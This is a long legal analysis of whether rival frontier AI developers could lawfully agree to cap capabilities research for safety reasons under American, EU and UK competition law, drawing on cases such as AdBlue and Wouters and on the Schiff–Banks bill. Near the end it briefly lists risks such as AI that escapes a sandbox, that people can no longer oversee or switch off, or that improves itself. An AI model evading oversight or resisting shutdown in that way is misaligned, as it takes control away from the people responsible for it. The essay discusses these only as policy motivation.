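Competitors have often agreed on safety rules without much legal trouble. The NCAA began with such an agreement. Eighteen people died playing college football in 1905, and President Theodore Roosevelt called Harvard, Princeton and Yale to a meeting to review the rules. In its 1984 case on televised games, the Supreme Court listed limits on physical violence among the rules that competing teams must agree on.

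How competitors write a standard matters as well as what it requires. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and to vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court let a verdict against one of the steel companies stand. It also said that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps companies from using them to block rivals.

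Felstead points out that a federal statute guarantees that standards bodies are judged under the rule of reason, and asks whether an auditor shared by the AI developers could qualify as one. It would need open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. Even if it qualified, the guarantee would not protect the developers, because it covers the organisation but not the companies that take part.

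AI developers could, for instance, support a standard under which nobody releases a model until independent testers have confirmed that it can't escape a sandbox. They could still compete to build the best model that passes. A bare cap on research spending includes no safety test. The four companies' agreement forbids a developer from spending $6 billion on harmless research but allows it to spend $4 billion on dangerous research. Calling the cap a standard would therefore not help the companies much, even if customers and smaller companies could vote on it.

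### A cap as part of a joint safety programme

US courts have long accepted some limits on competition that serve a larger, legitimate deal. The engineers' opinion traces this idea to *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, a 1711 English case in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete nearby for a limited time. Without such promises, few people would pay much for a business if the seller could reopen next door. Lawyers call the promise an ancillary restraint because it supports the sale and goes no further than the sale reasonably requires.

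In a modern example, *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), an appliance retailer and a building-supplies retailer built a shared store and promised not to sell each other's main products there. A federal appeals court applied the rule of reason because the promise made the joint project possible. Neither company would have wanted to bring in customers if its partner could then sell those customers the same goods.

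The four developers could create something similar by pooling staff, chips and unreleased models in a safety laboratory. Each might worry that the others would use its models or methods to speed up their own products. They could reasonably agree not to use the laboratory's results in capabilities research for six months, or to stop work on a model while the laboratory investigates it.

A cap on all research is much harder to connect to the laboratory. The cap saves the four companies a total of $20 billion a year. If the laboratory cost $2 billion, the cap would free ten times what the laboratory needed, and the companies could pay for it without any cap by each agreeing to contribute $500 million. Timing would matter too, because if the developers announced the laboratory a year after the cap, the laboratory would look like an excuse for the cap.

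The engineers' opinion also contains a footnote on safety that a developer might cite. According to the footnote, courts have upheld some limits on how a product is sold if the limits protect the public and don't harm competition. Its example is *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), in which a maker of hair products stopped a wholesaler from selling salon-strength products to the general public. But in that case one manufacturer was restricting its own distributor, and rival manufacturers remained free to compete.

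### Harm to third parties

Felstead points out that the people at risk from AI are mostly not parties to any sale, which is a good economic reason to distinguish the engineers' case. Competition tends to improve safety when buyers bear the danger, because they can choose a safer seller. But a subscriber to an AI service bears only a tiny part of the harm from a worldwide disaster, so has little reason to pay more to prevent it.

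But unsafe engineering also endangers people who did not hire the engineer, such as drivers crossing a bridge. The Society argued that low bids endangered the public, and the Court rejected that argument without limiting its reasoning to risks borne by clients. It accepted that competition might sometimes produce bad results, but held that judges still could not ask whether competition was desirable.

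*Alston* leaves room for a narrower argument. The NCAA's limits on pay harmed athletes, who sell their labour, while the claimed benefit went to fans, who buy entertainment. Both sides accepted that a court could weigh the harm to athletes against the benefit to fans. Some outside parties objected in their briefs, but the Supreme Court did not decide the issue because the parties to the case had not raised it. Even if courts allow such comparisons, a lower risk of catastrophe is not an increase in competition in any market.

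A bare cap could therefore be upheld only if the Supreme Court narrowed its ruling in the engineers' case, which a lower court couldn't do. A lower court might still consider safety when choosing a remedy. Federal courts ordinarily consider the public interest before granting a private plaintiff an injunction, so a judge who found the danger convincing might give the developers time to replace the cap with something narrower. In the engineers' case, the courts let the Society return with a rule aimed only at deceptively low bids. Subscribers could still claim damages for what they had already lost.

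### The Chamber of Commerce survey

On 17 November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, a survey of antitrust experts. The Chamber asked how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The experts could say that existing law was good enough, or that companies needed an exemption or official guidance. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. The panel was small and unnamed, and the Chamber quotes only seven answers, so the survey can't show how common each view is among antitrust lawyers.

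One of the seven experts thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety under existing law. A third wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. None of the seven defended an agreement simply to do less research.

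The most detailed objection was to the first option, which is to say that existing law permits a slowdown where safety requires it. The expert argued that this would invite agencies and courts to weigh lost competition against other benefits, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. Competition agencies also have no special knowledge of AI safety, and once they accepted safety as an excuse, they would find it harder to reject excuses based on other social and economic goals.

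That is a fair account of the case law and a reasonable concern about the agencies. But a court that may not weigh safety has to treat a spending cap that prevents a disaster the same as one that prevents nothing. The expert preferred guidance to an exemption from Congress because agencies can update guidance more easily. Guidance doesn't bind courts, though, so subscribers could still sue.

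## How European and UK regulators would assess it

Plaintiffs in Europe would not have to argue, as they would in an American court, about whether a research cap is a kind of output restriction. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Its first example is agreements that fix prices, and its second is agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The four developers have limited their investment in technical development, so an authority could prohibit their cap without calling it price fixing.

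The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains the same list. British criminal law is narrower. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, an individual can go to prison for agreeing to fix prices, limit supply or production, share out customers or rig bids, but the Act does not mention research. An executive who signed a research cap might therefore have a defence even if the company paid a large fine.

Hua and Belfield (2021) argue in *AI & Antitrust* (*Yale Journal of Law & Technology*) that AI developers can cooperate on safety without serious trouble under EU competition law if they structure the cooperation carefully.

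To establish that an agreement breaks Article 101, the authority must show that it restricts competition, either by object or by effect. Resembling an example in the article's text is not enough. A restriction by object is harmful enough by nature that no one has to prove its effects. The companies can then try to show that the agreement meets the four conditions for an exemption in Article 101(3). Even a restriction by object can in principle meet them, so a European authority has to consider a justification that an American court applying the per se rule would refuse to consider.

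### The carmakers' AdBlue agreement

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. According to the Commission's announcement, carried by EU Reporter, this was its first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development.

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Many diesel cars spray AdBlue, a solution of urea, into the exhaust, where it turns most of these gases into nitrogen and water. Removing more of the gases takes more AdBlue, so either the driver has to refill the tank more often or the car needs a bigger one, which costs money and takes up space.

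Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the head of its competition department, between June 2009 and October 2014 they coordinated the size of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and told one another how much AdBlue they assumed an average car would use. Each company therefore had little reason to fear that another would win customers with a longer range or with exhaust much cleaner than the law required.

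The European Commission considered the companies' conduct capable "by its very nature" of restricting competition on features of new cars, and so of limiting technical development and customers' choice, even though they had not agreed on car prices or sales volumes. Because it treated the conduct as a restriction by object, the Commission did not have to show how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been. According to EU Reporter, Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of competition policy, said that the companies had the technology to cut emissions by more than the law required but "avoided to compete" on using its full potential.

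Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission*. Volkswagen was fined €502 million after discounts for cooperating and settling. BMW, which got no discount for cooperating, was fined €373 million after a 10% discount for settling. The Commission also reduced every fine by 20% because the case was the first of its kind, as Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* explains. Without that reduction, BMW would have paid about €466 million. AI developers could hardly expect the same reduction, because the carmakers' case has already set a precedent.

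For an AI company, the fines could be much larger. The maximum fine, 10% of worldwide turnover, would be $6.5 billion for a company with Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion, which is more than each of the four developers saves in a year. Private claims can follow, and Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes that even Daimler remained exposed to them. Such claims can settle for far less than the amount sought. Hua and Belfield mention a £14 billion British claim against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers. It later settled for £200 million.

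All the carmakers admitted their involvement in exchange for lower fines, so no court has tested whether the Commission was right to call their agreement a restriction by object, which weakens the case as a precedent.

### Cooperation the Commission left alone

The letter lists eight other kinds of cooperation between the carmakers on AdBlue systems that the Commission's staff saw no reason to investigate further. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

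| What the carmakers did together | Why the staff did not pursue it | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company adapted it to its own cars | Shared test software that each developer runs on its own models |
| Focused joint development on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies | Joint work on one safety method |
| Standardised the filler neck | Every bottle and pump would fit, which saved money | A common format for incident reports |
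| Wrote specifications for parts | These set a minimum that each company could exceed | Minimum security requirements |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Suppliers could sell one product for every car | Common requirements for outside evaluators |
| Discussed warnings to refill the tank | Drivers probably didn't choose a car for its warnings | Common warnings to users |
| Discussed a supply network | Drivers needed somewhere to refill, and the companies pooled only anonymous data | Planning evaluation capacity from pooled forecasts |
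| Prepared a common position on future emissions laws | It concerned only legislation | Joint proposals for a law on pacing |

The Commission also looked at the carmakers' work on particle filters for petrol cars, but did not find enough evidence of a violation, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021).

Most of the cooperation on this list left each carmaker free to do better than the others. The specifications for parts are the clearest example, because they set a minimum. The agreement on tanks worked more like a cap. An AI developer that promises to meet a minimum security standard can still exceed it, but a promise to spend no more than $5 billion on capabilities research is a cap. The AI companies could probably campaign together for a legal speed limit too, but the letter warns that companies must not use such discussions to coordinate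 what they do in the market.

### How closely a research cap resembles the AdBlue agreement

The research cap and the carmakers' agreement both restrict product improvements rather than prices, so customers lose something they might have chosen. The cap is much broader because it covers every improvement to an AI model that comes from research. The carmakers coordinated on one system in diesel cars and kept competing on engines, comfort and safety.

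The developers could reply that the cap limits their research spending but not the results. BMW knew roughly what size of tank Daimler would fit. A developer that knows its rival will spend $5 billion on research still doesn't know what the rival will discover, so it has a reason to use its own $5 billion well. This difference is real, but the treaty's mention of "investment" weakens the argument. The Commission has also treated an agreement about another input, labour, as a restriction by object. In June 2025 it fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel reports. They had agreed not to hire each other's employees, as part of a wider cartel that also divided up markets, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*.

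The Commission could also point to working cleaning systems that the carmakers already had and chose not to use fully. An authority challenging a cap on AI research would lack comparable evidence, because nobody has built the models that the cap delays. That would be a serious problem if the authority had to prove effects, but less of one if the restriction is by object.

The carmakers' agreement, like the one in the American smog case, harmed outsiders, while the research cap is meant to protect them. This is the best reason to treat the two agreements differently, but a good purpose has not usually prevented the EU's Court of Justice from finding a restriction by object. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Irish beef processors had too many slaughterhouses and planned to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter, with those that stayed in business paying the others to leave.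 A study commissioned by the government and the industry had recommended cutting capacity. The Court held that an agreement can have a restrictive object even if it also pursues legitimate aims, and that the processors should raise the benefits under Article 101(3).

A different line of cases helps the developers a little. Since *Cartes Bancaires* (2014), the Court has insisted that authorities reserve the label "by object" for agreements harmful enough to make a study of their effects unnecessary. The developers could argue that nobody has enough experience of research caps to know whether they are that harmful. This argument would have a better chance for a waiting period triggered by a failed safety test than for a flat limit on spending, because the waiting period has some connection to a danger. Authorities would probably find that the flat limit is a restriction by object, given the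 wording of the treaty and the AdBlue decision.

### The four conditions for an exemption

Until 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an individual exemption. Now they must judge for themselves whether the agreement meets Article 101(3), and prove it if an authority disagrees. Constantin (2026) says in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that this change leaves Europe with no equivalent of the waiver Amodei wants from Washington. That is almost right, but the Commission may still declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement if the EU's public interest requires it, a power it never used in the first twenty years. It can also give informal guidance on new questions. In April 2020 it sent a comfort letter to drug makers that wanted to coordinate supplies of scarce hospital medicines for Covid-19 patients, though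 that cooperation was meant to increase output.

An agreement must first improve production or distribution, or promote "technical or economic progress". This is hard to show for an agreement to do less research. The developers would have to argue that a safer technology is a more advanced one, or point to the chips that the cap frees for serving customers. Cheaper or faster service counts as a benefit without any argument about catastrophe, but a cap alone does not commit the developers to providing it. A cap combined with a minimum share of compute for customers, like the 70% that Lifland and colleagues suggested, would be easier to defend.

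The restriction must also be indispensable. The developers' claim that nobody can slow down alone is stronger here than in America, because the Commission accepts in its Horizontal Guidelines that companies may need to cooperate to overcome a first-mover disadvantage, where the first company to adopt a costly improvement loses business to rivals. But the developers must show that each part of the agreement is reasonably necessary. The narrower measures that an American court would ask about might give much of the benefit, and it would be hard to show that limits on harmless research are indispensable.

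The companies must not be able to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The Commission accepts that even an industry-wide agreement can meet this condition if the members still compete vigorously in at least one important respect. The four developers would probably meet it, because they would still compete on price and service, and against open-weight models. An authority that regarded research as the main way AI companies compete might disagree.

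The remaining condition is that consumers receive "a fair share of the resulting benefit". Most arguments about agreements with a social purpose have succeeded or failed on this condition.

### What counts as a fair share

In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among members of CECED, the European association of household appliance makers, to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines. The members sold more than 90% of the washing machines in the EU. The agreement restricted competition by object because it controlled a feature of the product, and it removed some cheap models from the shops. But buyers would recover the higher price of the better machines through lower electricity bills in roughly 9 to 40 months. The Commission also estimated that the benefit to society from lower pollution was more than seven times the extra amount buyers paid. It said this benefit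 would have given consumers a fair share even if individual buyers had saved nothing.

The Commission has become more cautious since that last remark, though AI developers might quote it. The washing machine agreement was also an easier case, because it removed the worst products but left makers free to compete over better ones, and buyers could check the savings on their electricity bills.

The Dutch competition authority reached the opposite result on chicken in 2015. Supermarkets, farmers and meat processors had planned to replace the cheapest chicken in Dutch supermarkets with the "Chicken of Tomorrow", a slower-growing bird raised to higher welfare standards, with slightly more space. The authority surveyed shoppers and found that they valued the improvements at 82 cents a kilo, 68 for animal welfare and 14 for the environment. The improvements would have cost about €1.46 a kilo, leaving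 shoppers 64 cents a kilo worse off, so the agreement failed the authority's assessment.

Supermarkets then raised their standards separately, and by 2020 the authority found that the chicken they sold exceeded the standards in the rejected plan. Competition raised standards because shoppers could see a welfare label and some were willing to pay for it. An AI developer can't count on customers to pay for careful development in the same way, because a subscriber who pays extra for a carefully developed model still faces the risk from other developers' models.

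In 2013, the same authority considered a plan by Dutch energy companies to close five old coal power stations. It calculated that higher electricity prices would cost consumers more than the cleaner air was worth. It gave the plan no credit for cutting carbon dioxide, because under the EU's emissions trading system other companies could have used the permits the closed plants no longer needed. A research cap has a similar weakness if developers outside the agreement do more research in response. The comparison isn't exact, because a slowdown by an American developer gives a Chinese one no extra permits and may leave it with less research to copy. But the four developers would have to prove that the cap reduces the danger overall, not only in their own laboratories.

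The Commission now allows for "collective benefits" in its Horizontal Guidelines, meaning benefits that people receive whether or not they buy the product. It counts them only if the buyers substantially overlap with the people who benefit and the buyers' own share of the benefit at least makes up for their loss. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, but Europeans who pay more for a shirt do not benefit in that way from cleaner water where farmers grow the cotton.

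AI safety fits this test well, because an AI catastrophe would threaten subscribers along with everyone else. But the agreement in the earlier example would fail, because a subscriber lost $4 a month and received only $1 of the $6 total benefit.

That $1 was only an assumption, however. If a government values preventing one death at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the cap offsets the loss of $4 a month, or $48 a year, once it reduces a subscriber's chance of dying in an AI disaster by about five in a million each year. Anyone who takes the warnings of Amodei and the July signatories seriously would expect a successful pause to reduce the risk by far more. The developers' main difficulty would be proving this, because the Commission wants concrete and verifiable benefits, preferably supported by public authorities or recognised academic studies, and there is no agreed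 estimate of how much a research cap reduces the risk.

### Rules made in the public interest

Some agreements have escaped Article 101 without meeting the four conditions. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch Bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the rule reduced competition, but held that the Bar could reasonably consider it necessary to protect lawyers' independence and client confidentiality. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their bans for using the steroid nandrolone. They lost because the Court considered anti-doping rules lawful if they went no further than fair sport required.

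This is the European argument closest to the one the engineers' society wanted the US Supreme Court to accept. At first sight, a developer could use it to argue that the cap would restrict competition only as far as safety required.

The Court considered a safety argument of this kind in *API* (2014). An Italian law had given a body made up mostly of representatives of hauliers and their customers the task of setting minimum costs for road transport, below which hauliers could not charge. The stated aim was road safety, on the theory that underpaid hauliers would neglect their lorries and drive for too long. The Court rejected this argument because limits on driving hours and speed addressed the danger more directly, and nobody had shown how minimum prices improved safety. A research cap has a closer connection to its purpose, because slower research at least delays the dangerous systems.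 But a judge could still ask the developers whether sandboxes and safety tests would address the danger more directly.

On 21 December 2023 the Court made the argument much harder to use, in rulings on football's proposed Super League, the International Skating Union's threat to ban skaters who entered unauthorised races, and a Belgian dispute over quotas for home-grown footballers. It held that the reasoning in *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* does not apply to restrictions by object, so the parties to such a restriction have to rely on Article 101(3).

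Later rulings have confirmed the limit. In January 2024 the Court applied it to minimum fees set by the Bulgarian Bar, even though the reasoning was first developed in a case about a rule for lawyers. In October 2024 the Court applied it to FIFA rules that discouraged clubs from signing players who had broken their contracts, in a case brought by the former player Lassana Diarra.

If a court follows the AdBlue decision, the developers could not rely on *Wouters* either. To use it, they would have to persuade the court that their cap restricts competition by effect alone. They would then face the objection that four companies setting limits for themselves have no role comparable to that of the Dutch Bar or the sports bodies, which wrote rules for a whole profession or sport.

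### EU guidance on research and sustainability

The EU exempts many joint research agreements automatically. Under a regulation that took effect in July 2023, competitors may do research together or pay for it jointly if their combined market share is no more than 25%. They lose the exemption if they limit each other's freedom to do independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work is over. The four developers' cap would not qualify, because it involves no joint research, covers every field, and would almost certainly exceed the market-share limit. The UK's exemption also requires that companies competing to innovate face at least three comparable research efforts outside the agreement. A cap that bound all the leading developers would leave fewer than three.

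The chapter on sustainability looks more promising because the Commission offers what Constantin calls a "soft safe harbour" to competitors that agree on a sustainability standard. To qualify, they must let anyone interested take part and leave participants free to adopt a stricter standard for themselves. Participants may exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires. The standard must not cause a significant rise in price or fall in quality, unless the participants together have 20% of the market or less.

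The Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure as well as the climate. A lawyer could argue that it also includes preventing an AI catastrophe. A research cap would technically satisfy the rule on stricter standards, because any developer could choose to do less research than the cap allows. But the cap is meant to slow improvements in quality, and the members would have far more than 20% of the market.

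The same chapter also says that if companies can show that an agreement mainly serves a sustainability aim, and this raises reasonable doubt that it is harmful by nature, the Commission will examine its effects instead of condemning it by object. However, one of the Commission's examples of a restriction by object, in which competitors agree to develop technology only as far as the legal minimum requires, closely resembles the AdBlue case.

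Whether AI safety counts as a sustainability benefit may matter less than it seems. The Commission's reasoning about collective benefits rests on the overlap between buyers and beneficiaries, and does not require the benefit to be environmental. It applies Article 101(3), which does not mention sustainability. AI developers could therefore use the reasoning on consumers' fair share of the benefits even if AI safety fell outside the safe harbour, though they would still need the evidence to support it.

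### The UK's exception for climate agreements

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is more generous than the European Commission to agreements that fight climate change. Under its Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023, the CMA counts the benefit of these agreements to all UK consumers. For other environmental agreements, it generally expects the consumers who bear the cost to receive enough of the benefit in return, as the Commission does.

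If the CMA treated AI safety in the same way, the cap in the example could pass, because the total benefit of $6 exceeds the $4 a month that a British subscriber loses. This assumes that the people who gain the other $5 live in the UK. If four-fifths of that $5 went to people abroad, the UK total would be $2 and the cap would fail again. Most of the benefit of preventing a worldwide disaster would fall outside Britain, as most of the benefit of cutting carbon emissions does.

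The CMA justified its climate exception by the scale of the threat from climate change, the urgency of dealing with it and the country's binding commitments. Supporters of pacing would claim the first two for AI but can't claim the third, because the UK has a legal target for greenhouse gases and none for the pace of AI research. Officials can also value a cut in emissions by multiplying the tonnes of carbon saved by a published value per tonne, but there is no similar unit for AI risk. The CMA confined its guidance to environmental agreements and left out those with wider social aims, so extending the exception to AI would be a new policy.

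The procedure might be easier to copy than the exception. Under the CMA's "open-door" policy, companies can discuss a green agreement with officials beforehand, and the CMA does not expect to fine them if they follow its advice. The CMA used this policy to advise the conservation charity WWF on a plan for supermarkets to make their suppliers set climate targets. AI developers would find a similar service useful for joint tests and waiting periods, although it would not stop customers from suing them.

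### Official statements in 2026

On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed the idea of pacing in a speech to the European Parliament. She said she would invite "the main frontier labs" to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She reasoned that the heads of the most advanced companies had themselves called for a slowdown. She gave no date and named no companies (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026). She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

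Von der Leyen's offer to support "industry efforts" is not legal clearance. The phrase could mean evaluators, shared tests or a limit on research, and she did not mention Article 101. Her competition officials may be less enthusiastic, since the EU's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An American official quoted in the same report was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

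The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) seems to have said nothing in public about agreements to slow AI research, and has focused on consumers instead. In its *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published on 24 November about a personal AI agent, it stressed that ordinary consumer protection law applies to AI products, including the rule that companies must not leave out key information when they sell them. If a developer sold annual subscriptions by promising rapid improvement after secretly agreeing to slow its research, it might face action over the advertising as well as the agreement.

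## When a government sets or approves the limit

If Congress limited each frontier developer to $5 billion of capabilities research a year, the four developers would spend the same amount as under their own agreement, and their subscribers would wait just as long for better models. But nobody could sue the developers under Section 1 of the Sherman Act for obeying the law, because they would not have made an agreement with each other.

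The Supreme Court distinguished government price limits from private price fixing in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Voters in Berkeley, California, had capped rents, and landlords argued that this amounted to price fixing. The Court found no agreement, because the city had imposed the ceiling and the landlords had to obey it. It added that if landlords had agreed among themselves to stabilise rents, concern for their tenants would not have been a defence.

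Who decides on a research cap matters because legislators can hear from both the customers it would harm and the people it would protect, and they don't receive the $5 billion that each developer saves. They may still choose badly, or choose what the companies want, but voters can replace them.

Officials can also permit, supervise or encourage a limit that companies have worked out themselves. American law offers several ways to do this, and they protect companies to very different degrees.

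| Route | Protection from federal enforcers | Protection from private suits | Would it cover the four developers' cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law that sets the cap | Full | Full | Yes |
| Federal exemption for agreements | As far as its wording goes | Only if it includes them | Depends on the wording |
| State regulation | Full | Full | Only if a state adopts the cap and supervises it |
| Joint lobbying | Full | Full | No, only the request for a cap |
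| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence | A defence | Only if federal officials approve it |
| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason | Rule of reason and single damages | No |
| Letter from an agency | Usually, while the letter stands | None | Very unlikely |

### State regulation and joint lobbying

States can replace competition with regulation, even when people elsewhere bear the cost. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a raisin grower challenged a California programme that let growers sell only 30% of their crop freely and gave a committee control of the rest to keep prices up. California grew nearly all the country's raisins, so shoppers in every state paid more. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the Sherman Act does not restrain a state acting as a government. A Californian cap on AI research would similarly affect customers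 across the country, since several of the leading developers are based there.

But a state can't simply give companies permission to break the Sherman Act. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), it must clearly state a policy of limiting competition and actively supervise what private companies do under that policy. California failed the second requirement because it enforced the prices wine producers chose without checking whether those prices were reasonable. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), the Court held that the power to reject companies' prices is not enough supervision unless officials actually review the prices.

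A state board run by competitors also needs supervision to be immune from antitrust law. Most members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists, and the board told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused the board immunity because no disinterested official had reviewed its decision.

California could therefore protect the developers by having an agency set the cap, inspect their compute records and change the cap when the evidence changed. A law that let the four companies choose a cap and file it with the state would probably not protect them. Either law might also not last long, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

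Companies can lobby for a law together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had run a publicity campaign to persuade officials to restrict lorries, partly through groups that looked independent. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint attempts to influence legislation, even by companies that hope to hurt a competitor. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it extended this protection to lobbying executive officials. The four developers could therefore jointly draft and lobby for a bill that caps their own research spending.

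AI companies could not start the slowdown early to put pressure on Congress. The Washington lawyers who stopped taking court-appointed cases also wanted government action, and they argued that *Noerr* protected them. The Supreme Court disagreed, because any restraint in *Noerr* would have come from the law the railways wanted, while the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to get a law passed.

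The 1998 settlement between the largest American tobacco companies and 46 states shows how unclear the boundary can be. The companies agreed to make annual payments and restrict their advertising, and cigarette wholesalers sued, calling the deal a cartel. In 2001 a federal appeals court found that the wholesalers had described an antitrust violation and that the states did not supervise prices closely enough for *Parker* to apply. The court still protected the companies because it considered negotiating a settlement with governments a form of petitioning. A research cap that developers negotiated with a group of states might get the same protection, but relying on it would be risky.

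### Approval under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 lets companies make "voluntary agreements" with one another and use them as a defence in antitrust cases, including private ones. The section is permanent, so the developers would not need a new law.

The president must first find that conditions exist that may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it. Federal officials sponsor the agreement and chair the meetings, and the antitrust agencies can attend. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor action without any agreement could reasonably achieve its purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. A company that relies on the agreement as a defence to an antitrust claim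 must prove that it acted within the agreement, and loses that defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 to let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies for the pandemic. Shipping companies have similar agreements to carry military cargo. These agreements are meant to increase supply, and a research cap would reduce it, but Section 708 only requires an agreement to help provide for the national defence. A president who believed Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over much of the internet could plausibly find that a cap meets that requirement.

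The attorney general's finding would be harder to get for the four developers' flat cap, because outside evaluators or a waiting period might achieve much of the same purpose with less effect on competition. A limit on research into AI that improves itself would be more likely to receive the finding.

### Research notices and agency letters

The joint ventures that Duso and colleagues studied had registered under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Members that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing pay actual damages rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust case. Courts judge a venture under the rule of reason whether or not its members send a notice.

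The Act doesn't help the four developers because it excludes agreements that restrict output, as *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out. It also excludes agreements that limit members' other research, unless the limit is reasonably needed to stop them from misusing the venture's confidential information or results. A joint safety laboratory could therefore keep its members from using one another's secrets in new models, but a general limit on their research budgets falls outside the Act even if the laboratory itself qualifies.

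Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department's answer, called a business review letter, states its present intentions, which it can later change. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Just Security notes that both procedures often take months, so they are of little use to companies that have just found a dangerous flaw in their models.

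The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, cites a July 2020 letter from the US Justice Department about a platform that licenses 5G patents for many owners. The department thought the platform was unlikely to harm competition, partly because each owner could still license its patents separately. A research cap lacks this safeguard, because a member that did extra research would break the cap.

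A letter also requires a definite plan to assess. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-minded project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. Felstead thinks carrying out this promise might amount to an agreement to restrict output, but the charter doesn't define such a project or specify how close it must be.

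### What European law protects

Article 101 covers only what companies do on their own initiative. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the article does not apply if national law requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete. Companies that still have a choice remain liable, even if officials encouraged the conduct.

A national law gives less protection if it conflicts with EU competition rules. Italian law once required match manufacturers to join a consortium that shared out production. In 2003 the Court held that the Italian competition authority had to set such a law aside. The authority could not punish the companies for what the law had forced them to do, but it could punish them if they continued after its decision to set the law aside became final. A cap in an EU regulation would avoid this problem, because it would not depend on the law of one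 member state.

An American exemption would not protect the developers in Europe. American wood pulp exporters had fixed prices through an association that US law exempted from the Sherman Act. When the Commission fined companies in the industry, the exporters argued that Europe should respect the American policy. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in its 1988 *Wood Pulp* judgment because the American law allowed export cartels but did not require them. The four developers would be in the same position if Congress merely let them agree on a cap, but they would have a much stronger defense if Congress ordered each of them to stay below it.

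In the United Kingdom, the ban on anticompetitive agreements does not apply to agreements that companies make to comply with a legal requirement. Ministers can also exclude agreements from the ban for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. They did this in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate supplies during the pandemic.

### The agencies' inquiry and the Schiff–Banks bill

The Justice Department and the FTC took public comments on new guidelines for competitor collaboration from 23 February to 24 April 2026. ICLE reports that both agencies acknowledge the need for new guidelines. But Just Security wrote after the bill's introduction in July that the agencies had not yet issued any on AI security, and the Chamber of Commerce's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

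The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act went further than guidance could. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with two House members. They modelled it on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Just Security's account of the bill comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill.

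The bill lists six kinds of risk, including AI that helps build biological weapons, AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other risks. Companies could share information about these risks and help one another deal with them. They could also coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model, if they notified the Justice Department first.

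A company that relied on the bill in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to deal with a listed risk. The department could still ask a judge to stop the conduct if it broke antitrust law. A judge could stop even a good-faith delay if it was likely to make the danger worse.

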